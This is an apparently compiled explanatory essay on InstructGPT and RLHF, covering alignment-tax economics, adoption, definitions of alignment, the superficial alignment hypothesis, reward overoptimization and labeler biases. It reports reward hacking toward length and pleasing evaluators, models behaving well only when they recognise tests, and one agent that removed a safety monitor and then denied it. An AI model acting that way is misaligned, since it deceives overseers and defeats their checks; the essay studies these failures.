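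For GPT-3, this last delay was about nine months. OpenAI had to collect prompts, example answers and comparisons, train three kinds of model in sequence, and have people evaluate the results. Most steps needed some debugging and repetition. By the time Leike wrote the essay, shortly after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI could produce a "pretty good" model in three months by reusing data and code. He warned against assuming this improvement would continue, because more capable models would need AI-assisted evaluation, and the infrastructure for that was still under development.

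Researchers had usually measured performance taxes as lost points on benchmarks, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Leike proposed measuring the extra computing power an aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned model's performance. This is easier to convert into money. One way to use the extra computing power is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a person or program keeps the best one. If the aligned model always needs two answers to do as well as the unaligned model does with one, it uses twice the computing power and the tax is 100%.

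Leike's next example contains a slip. He supposed that a model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks and calculated a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. As a reader pointed out, the model would have written one of those four answers anyway. The other 90% of tasks cost the same as before, so the total is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$$

and the tax is 30%. In general, if a share f of tasks needs n answers each, the tax is f(n − 1).

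The measure works only when extra answers can make up for the loss and something can reliably pick the best one. Best-of-n might fix an occasional translation mistake, but it would help much less with a model that writes the same story every time.

Leike thought that usability more than made up for these losses. Base models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you", and he expected most customers to prefer InstructGPT even to a base model given much more computing power. He reckoned that InstructGPT's performance tax was negative for most uses, if ease of use counts as part of alignment.

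### Why cost should matter for adoption

Leike considered a market in which several companies have equally capable base models, and one company aligns its model with a method that makes it worse at some task. Customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a rival whose model is less aligned but better at it. Switching is especially easy for API customers, so Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. The aligned model would lose market share, and other companies would learn to avoid the method.

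This is a reason to expect expensive methods to fail, but not to expect cheap ones to spread. InstructGPT was also popular with customers, so it is hard to tell how much low cost and high demand each contributed to any adoption.

The argument also matters less for the last part of OpenAI's plan than for the first. An AI system that does alignment research does not have to win customers, so its developers can tolerate a much larger performance tax. In Leike's example, untaxed alignment work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. The exception is if each generation of models has a higher performance tax than the last, because the taxes then compound.

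If researchers instead need a single solution that works for all future systems, what matters is whether humanity can raise the full cost of finding it in time. Leike thought a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable in some cases. Delay would matter more, because if alignment research can't keep up with AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

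### The record of adoption

OpenAI was the first company to adopt InstructGPT. It made the models the default on its API in January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing. Customers could still choose GPT-3, so their use of InstructGPT is evidence of demand. OpenAI's own adoption is weaker evidence that a low alignment tax leads companies to adopt alignment methods, because OpenAI had spent years developing this one and had its own reasons to use it.

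Many readers in 2022 missed that OpenAI trained its API models with a slightly different method from the one in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI mentioned this in January only in a footnote, and explained the method later in an index of its models. It trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which it sold through the API, by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on answers from earlier models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It did not use PPO against a reward model until text-davinci-003, which came out in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT.

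In its August plan, OpenAI called RLHF its main technique for aligning its deployed models, but its leading API models at the time had not gone through reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The statement is defensible if "RLHF" covers any training guided by human ratings, as some researchers use the term. In the forum thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little as an organization to correct a mistake that was easy to make.

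Because of this difference, API customers' preferences in 2022 support the plan's case for training on human ratings in general, but they are much weaker evidence for the reinforcement learning step, which took 60 of the 64.9 petaflop/s-days of compute.

Other developers adopted the full method fairly quickly. Leike noted that ChatGPT, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant all went through the same steps as InstructGPT, from collecting prompts to reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's history of these methods, by 2024 Meta's Llama 3 and the open Tülu 3 models used extended versions of the InstructGPT recipe.

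DeepMind and Anthropic, the first of these companies to follow OpenAI, had close personal ties to it. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's project to apply human feedback to language models, left for DeepMind, and many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI. These people already knew the method and believed in it, so the two companies' choice is weak evidence of how a company without that belief would weigh the costs. Meta is a better test. It adopted the method after ChatGPT had shown how well such a product could do, which suggests that demand mattered at least as much as low cost.

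### Reinforcement learning is no longer a small expense

Reinforcement learning now uses a far larger share of AI companies' computing power than it did in 2022. Lambert's November 2026 talk includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute, including what they use to serve customers. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. Counting only these two categories, post-training rose from about 7% of training compute to 89%. The figures for the most recent quarters are projections, but the newsletter Signal to Noise gave a similar figure of 80% in early 2026. As recently as January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described every company's spending on the newer kind of reinforcement learning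 as small.

Companies use this spending mainly to make models better at tasks such as mathematics and programming, not for alignment. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and reinforcement learning alone, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published similar evidence in December 2026. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predicted text about equally well before further training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

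Because fine-tuning used so little compute and data, OpenAI reasoned in January 2022 that it mostly unlocked existing abilities. That reasoning does not apply to reinforcement learning at its present scale. Kaplan treats this kind of training as a possible source of alignment problems. He warned that if regulators or companies limited only pretraining, developers might do more reinforcement learning and add to the risks.

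The tasks have changed along with the amount of compute. InstructGPT wrote one answer per episode. Lambert also describes a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with two minutes and one turn for following an instruction. The data has become more expensive too. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that SemiAnalysis analysts expect the leading laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026, and that one high-quality software engineering task for reinforcement learning can cost more than $10,000. At that price, the $400,000 assumed above for all of InstructGPT's feedback would buy fewer than 40 tasks.

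The low cost of InstructGPT therefore does not indicate what post-training costs now. Post-training is now expensive, but the expense is not an alignment tax, because companies pay it to make their models more capable. If anything, their willingness to spend so much suggests that cost is a small obstacle when customers want the result.

### Would developers pay for safety that customers dislike?

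The main objection to treating InstructGPT's success as evidence about adoption is that RLHF made GPT-3 a better product, so companies would have wanted it even if nobody had been worried about alignment. Its spread does not show that developers will accept a safety measure that makes a product less useful or less popular. InstructGPT did not test this either, because OpenAI trained it to put helpfulness first and left refusals for later. Leike acknowledged in his essay that the preference results did not account for content restrictions, which might reduce performance by blocking legitimate requests.

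Leike's own example suggests that this kind of safety can drive customers away. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and reached more users. Leike cautioned that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. The case still fits his argument about competition better than InstructGPT does, because it involves safeguards with an obvious drawback for users.

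Developers have since accepted some of these drawbacks. Chatbots' refusals annoy some customers and sometimes block innocent questions, but they also protect the company's brand, which a model that insults people or helps with crimes can damage. Monitoring is a clearer example. Lambert cites OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring its models' written reasoning adds about 20% to the monitored systems' inference compute. In Leike's terms, that resembles a 20% performance tax, twice the level he thought might be prohibitive, and OpenAI reported it at a time of strong competition.

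This shows that a company will sometimes bear a substantial extra cost for safety, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI gave the figure after an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it had a recent and concrete reason for concern. Monitoring also costs the company money without making its models' answers less helpful. A plan for aligning AGI could need some measures that customers notice and dislike, and that guard against a harm nobody has yet seen. Those would be much harder to justify commercially.

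### Did RLHF's commercial success help safety?

Some people who worry about AI risk think that RLHF's popularity did harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up the development of dangerous systems. About two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on the method, responded in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the work had been worth doing. More ambitious proposals, such as recursive reward modeling and debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge), also require a model to learn from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He argued that someone had to make the basic version work before others would take its deeper problems seriously.

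He thought the commercial side effects were small. RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered to them. He also thought holding it back might have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress might have come more abruptly when they found out. His "wild" guess was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

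Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. A week after the post, Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

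Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano gave more weight to its free, simple chat interface and to the fact that the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success with supervised training on good conversations. Habryka replied that RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from making the kind of offensive or controversial statements that had ruined earlier ones.

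Habryka's example was Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Sydney showed what a company could expect from the next best method, and Habryka considered that result commercially unviable. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. It often repeated itself, which other models trained without RLHF did not do.

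The InstructGPT experiments give some support to each side. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. But supervised training on highly rated answers is a stronger alternative than that SFT model, and it was good enough for OpenAI's main commercial models through most of 2022. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement, though commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two models.

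When Christiano and Habryka compared numbers, they were closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was 2–5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was more like 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI. He also worried that more large companies in the race would make AI harder to regulate. Both ranges are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of that.

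Another commenter argued that the safety researchers who worked on RLHF either achieved nothing, if companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano rejected both conclusions, arguing that developing a method sooner matters even if someone would have developed it eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but it means his case depends on how large those benefits were.

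Christiano's view of the market is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the adoption argument. If RLHF added little to revenue, it did little to speed up AI, but its commercial success is also poor evidence that customers reward alignment. If RLHF was the reason ChatGPT succeeded, there is much better evidence that customers want alignment, but RLHF also did more to speed up AI.

His most important concession was that researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that worked better with small models. Developing RLHF early was supposed to allow an early start on methods that build on it, such as debate and breaking hard tasks into smaller ones. He had expected these methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100.

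## Does a preference win show alignment, or only a more usable model?

Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but whether this means InstructGPT was better aligned depends on the definition of alignment, which Ouyang and colleagues called "a vague and confusing topic". Some researchers define alignment by what a model does, which is all a preference test measures. Others define it by what the model is trying to do or whether its aims are good.

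### Rival definitions

Leike's own definition of alignment comes from his time at DeepMind, when Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. This definition covers only behavior, whatever the reasons behind it. By that standard, the preference win is fairly good evidence of alignment, because labelers tried to infer what each customer wanted and judged that InstructGPT provided it more often. The win shows an improvement over GPT-3, not full alignment, but Leike and colleagues were aiming for enough trust to say that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

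Under a narrower definition, also common among alignment researchers, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes fails through ignorance. A preference win is weak evidence of alignment in this sense, because a model with other aims can also give good answers when doing so serves those aims.

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models using a third definition of alignment, close to that of Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, in which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. The preference win is mainly evidence about helpfulness, and the separate tests of truthfulness and harm had mixed results.

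Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that an AI system could align with:

- instructions, meaning what a person literally asks for;
- expressed intentions, meaning what the person meant by it;
- revealed preferences, meaning what the person's behavior suggests they prefer;
- informed or ideal preferences, meaning what they would want with better information and reasoning;
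- interests, meaning what is actually good for them;
- values, meaning what is morally right by some standard.

InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following both instructions and intentions. The labelers were not the users, so their rankings are not quite the users' revealed preferences. Customers' choice of InstructGPT on the API comes closer. Neither is direct evidence about interests or values.

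Gabriel argued that no amount of data on people's choices could close this gap, because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly says that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to what people expect to get).

Values are harder to test, however. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining them as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding any that are merely a means to something else. A researcher could then ask people which criteria they used to make a choice. OpenAI did not systematically collect such reasons for InstructGPT's rankings.

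### One question, two answers

Suppose someone left cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks whether it will be safe to eat if they reheat it thoroughly. One answer cheerfully but wrongly tells them that the heat will kill any bacteria, and suggests a recipe for fried rice. Another bluntly and correctly tells them to throw the rice away, because some bacteria that grow in cooked rice leave a toxin that survives reheating.

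| What the model should align with | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Neither, on a literal reading | Both respond to the question |
| Intentions | Blunt | The user wants to avoid getting ill |
| Trying to do what the operator wants | Impossible to tell from the text | It depends on what the model believed and was aiming for |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | Blunt | The cheerful answer could be honest, but it is unhelpful and harmful |
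| Revealed preferences | Whichever the user picks | A user who has never heard of the toxin may pick the cheerful one |
| Informed preferences | Blunt | The user would pick it if they knew about the toxin |
| Interests | Blunt | It protects the user's health |
| Values | Probably blunt | Most moral views put a true warning above a pleasant tone |

A labeler's ranking records only which answer came higher. If 60% of labelers don't know about the toxin and prefer the cheerful answer, while the other 40% prefer the blunt one, an accurate reward model will score the cheerful answer higher by

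$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

and reinforcement learning will make that answer more likely. Leike and colleagues distinguished the alignment of the reward model from the alignment of the model trained on its scores. In this case the language model does what the reward model rewards, and the reward model correctly predicts the labelers. The error comes from what the labelers knew.

A correct ranking can also be uninformative, because it doesn't record why labelers chose an answer. If the blunt answer wins, they may have chosen it because it warned about the toxin or because it was shorter.

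*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferring something as a good example of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A labeler might find a cheerful answer to be better customer service and still want the user to receive a blunt one. The paper concludes that preferences can serve as proxies for people's values but should not themselves be the target of alignment.

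Preference can still be a valid measure of alignment with intentions, but the labeler has to know what the user wanted, be able to tell whether an answer provides it, and rank the answers on that basis. In 2018, Leike and colleagues stated similar assumptions, namely that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. All of these conditions probably hold well enough for a request for a short story about a bear and a seal, but some labelers can't tell which answer to the rice question is right.

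### Why the win looks like alignment

GPT-3 often failed to use abilities it had. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains a short program and a question about what one of its lists is for. In the output they printed, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so its failure was not just a lack of ability.

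In its 2021 paper on Codex, a code-writing model, OpenAI treated this kind of failure as misalignment because the model could have given the answer the user wanted but gave another. Leike's distinction between capability and alignment leads to the same conclusion. InstructGPT reduced the failure, so by these definitions it was better aligned.

The small InstructGPT model's win over the much larger GPT-3 is better evidence than the 85% win rate that labelers' rankings measured more than general ability. GPT-3 should have had any general advantage in knowledge or reasoning, so it should have won if the rankings had measured only general ability.

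InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, but when a prompt in French asked for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, the model wrote one in French. GPT-3 replied with a list of other story ideas. This suggests that InstructGPT had learned something more general than a format for each familiar task. The evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the model followed such instructions. They also noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

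InstructGPT was still partly misaligned by the same standard of unused ability. When the TruthfulQA prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods. It could apparently have avoided some of the false statements it made by default.

### Why it may show only usability

A preference score mixes good aims with ability, format, length and tone. Suppose, as a simplification, that each contributes separately to the log-odds of winning:

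$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta_{\text{intent}} + \Delta_{\text{ability}} + \Delta_{\text{style}}$$

InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 makes the total 1.73 in log-odds. The three parts could be 1.5, 0.1 and 0.13, in which case InstructGPT wins mostly by following the user's intent, or 0.5, 0.4 and 0.83, in which case style matters most. We can't tell which from the win rate alone.

Labelers also marked specific faults in the answers, which gives a little evidence about why they preferred InstructGPT. It attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 did, so following the user's intent probably explains at least some of the preference. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't report a comparison of answers matched for length or tone.

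Leike and colleagues had described the same problem with other scores. BLEU is a poor proxy for good translation and gives degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly. A reward model trained on rankings is a much richer measure, but it is also a proxy.

The effect of prompting is further evidence that much of the gain was in usability. A good few-shot prompt cut InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 roughly in half without changing any of GPT-3's parameters, so closing much of the gap did not require giving the model new aims. Someone who defines alignment by behavior can reply that the prompt also aligned GPT-3 while it was in place, and that the result shows only that this kind of alignment was easy to get.

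Getting GPT-3 to follow instructions was probably easy because it was only continuing text, not working against its users. A list of story ideas, for example, is a plausible continuation of a request for a story. Making such a model answer is mostly *elicitation*, or bringing out an ability it already has. Aligning a model that understood the request but pursued a conflicting aim would be a different and probably harder problem, and InstructGPT's success provides little evidence about it.

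Eliciting a model's abilities also makes it more useful for any purpose, including harmful ones. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 even at writing offensive text on request, so it was more obedient without having better values.

This obedience is not a failure by Leike and colleagues' definition, because they had set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and when it should disobey, but it is a failure if alignment means alignment with values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, though it allows that following them may be a step towards something better. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

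### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues generalized the usability reading in a paper on a model called LIMA. They showed that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment training teaches it which formats to use with people.

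InstructGPT's data fits the claim about knowledge. There are 362,880 ways to put nine answers in order, so one ranking contains at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits of information. Even if every one of the 33,207 prompts for the reward model had nine answers, the rankings would contain at most

$$33{,}207 \times 18.5 \approx 614{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 77 \text{ kilobytes}$$

Allowing for ties raises the limit to about 94 kilobytes. The answers contain much more text, but language models wrote most of them. GPT-3 could learn from the labelers' choices which of its abilities to use, but it could not have learned much about the world from them.

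Later studies found similar patterns in other models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning mainly changes a model's stylistic words, and that trying to add new knowledge during it worsens hallucination. In a *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) experiment, the base model Llama 3 70B generated most of each output, and a few stylistic words, such as "Sure", were enough to make its output as narrow and predictable as an aligned model's. The experiment measured predictability, so it does not show that a few words also give a base model an aligned model's judgment.

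Critics replied that many abilities keep improving with much more post-training. If a base model already had them, they argued, its performance should level off after a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, traced the dispute to undefined words like "knowledge" and "capabilities", and offered a measure in their place:

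$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here T is a task, such as grade-school mathematics, and δ is a target score, such as 90%. P is a computer program that can use a model with parameters θ, and C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the target. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, so C makes the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis comparable. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

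Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance.

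Both sides were therefore partly right. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, as Zhou and colleagues thought, and post-training makes that performance easy to reach. But reaching all of it can take a lot more information, as the critics thought.

None of this settles whether a model is aligned in the sense OpenAI's plan requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that models are "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety research. A change that takes little information can still matter a great deal. For example, an instruction to tell users the truth even when they won't like it takes fewer than 100 bytes, and it could change the answer about the rice. The results support the view that InstructGPT's training mostly elicited existing abilities, but they don't show that the change in behavior was trivial. They do give a reason to worry about how durable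 the change was, because changes that take little information may also be easy to undo.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would hold ability fixed and make truth conflict with pleasing the user. Researchers could start with a base model given a good few-shot prompt, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with RLHF. They would ask all three many neutrally worded factual questions, repeating each question several times, and keep only the questions that each model answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

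They would then ask the same questions under pressure. For example, the user might hope for a particular answer, or mention having already given friends the wrong one. They would mainly measure how often each version abandons a correct answer it can give. If RLHF only makes a model easier to use, the RLHF version should abandon about as many correct answers as the prompted base model. It should abandon fewer if the training taught it to serve the user's intentions, and more if the training taught it to please the user.

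Suppose 500 questions pass the first stage, and the prompted base model gives up 90 correct answers (18%) while the RLHF version gives up 40 (8%). If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{500} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percentage points. A difference of 10 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the experiment would not have to be large.

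A second part would test the labelers by having them compare answers of equal length in four versions: warm and correct, warm and wrong, blunt and correct, and blunt and wrong. Half the labelers would also get a sheet with the relevant facts. If labelers without the sheet chose the warm, wrong answer about the rice over the blunt, correct one, and those with the sheet made the opposite choice, a warm tone would raise a model's ordinary win rate wherever labelers lack knowledge.

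Even this experiment could not show why a model told the truth. A model might tell the truth under pressure because it had learned that evaluators check for honesty. To test that, researchers would need situations the model did not recognize as tests, or a way to read its aims from its internal workings.

### Instructions and values in the 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI now describes the goal in terms closer to Gabriel's distinctions. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both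 (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec rejects both literal obedience and the pursuit of approval. A passage reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because the second replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision.

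In Gabriel's terms, the model should use informed preferences to decide what to tell the user, then do what the user decides, within limits on harm. For the rice question, the model should explain the toxin even if the user is hoping for a yes, then leave the choice to them. Mowshowitz thought many of the Spec's new examples were too easy because several principles lead to the same answer, so the examples give little guidance when principles conflict.

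OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

A win rate cannot measure how well a model follows such a document, because much of what it measures is immediate approval. OpenAI has instead used an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions include the Model Spec. To check the grading criteria, OpenAI wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or noncompliant, and compared the grader's results with those labels. This method tests whether an answer meets a written standard rather than which answer people like, but a grader without information about the toxin could still pass the cheerful answer.

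## What happens when people prefer the wrong answer?

In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI warned that models might learn to give evaluators the answers they want to hear instead of true ones. InstructGPT showed a mild version of this problem when it hedged on easy questions, probably because its labelers had rewarded hedging as humility. Ouyang and colleagues thought they could greatly reduce the hedging by having labelers search for prompts that triggered it and adding those prompts to the training data.

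A reward model can mispredict what people would prefer. It can also correctly predict that they will prefer a bad answer, as with the question about rice. Collecting more comparisons helps with mispredictions but doesn't correct mistakes that most labelers share.

### Reward overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published two months after the plan, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how hard a developer can train against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. Having people rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model chose one answer from each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language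 model against a proxy and had the gold model score the results.

They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing the answer. With either method, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

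R is the gain in gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, measures how far the answers have moved. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement diminishes. Both constants differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training objective.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers, and falls to zero when d is 4. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

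Random errors in the proxy explain only part of this pattern. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the proxy happened to overrate it. If the errors are random and their variance is a third of the variance in true quality, about three-quarters of any gain in score is real:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75$$

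Quality would then improve more slowly than the score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length even after it stops helping. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

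Proxies held up better under optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and use them to retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the final gain from reinforcement learning.

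Methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods well, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

More feedback does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain in true quality:

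$$\text{gain} \sim \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much larger than log M, further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely. Increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 11%. A plain logarithm fit some of the results equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

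These experiments treat the gold model's choices as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation, because real labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### Confident answers and long answers

People are worse at finding errors in a confident answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models, which were sometimes given a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

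| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers' labels are not a neutral standard, but the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is too wide for that to explain much of it. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

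Other crowdworkers rated overall quality by whatever criteria they liked. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, though better answers may also sound more assertive. In a related test, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did. OpenAI's labelers, who were told to reward humility, apparently produced a bias against assertive answers. Labeling instructions can therefore change which style people reward, but they can also overcorrect.

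Length is easier to study because a program can measure it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter models using three sets of preference data: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band, which shows how much of the gain did not come from longer answers. They also trained models with a reward based only on length.

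| Data | Average length before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

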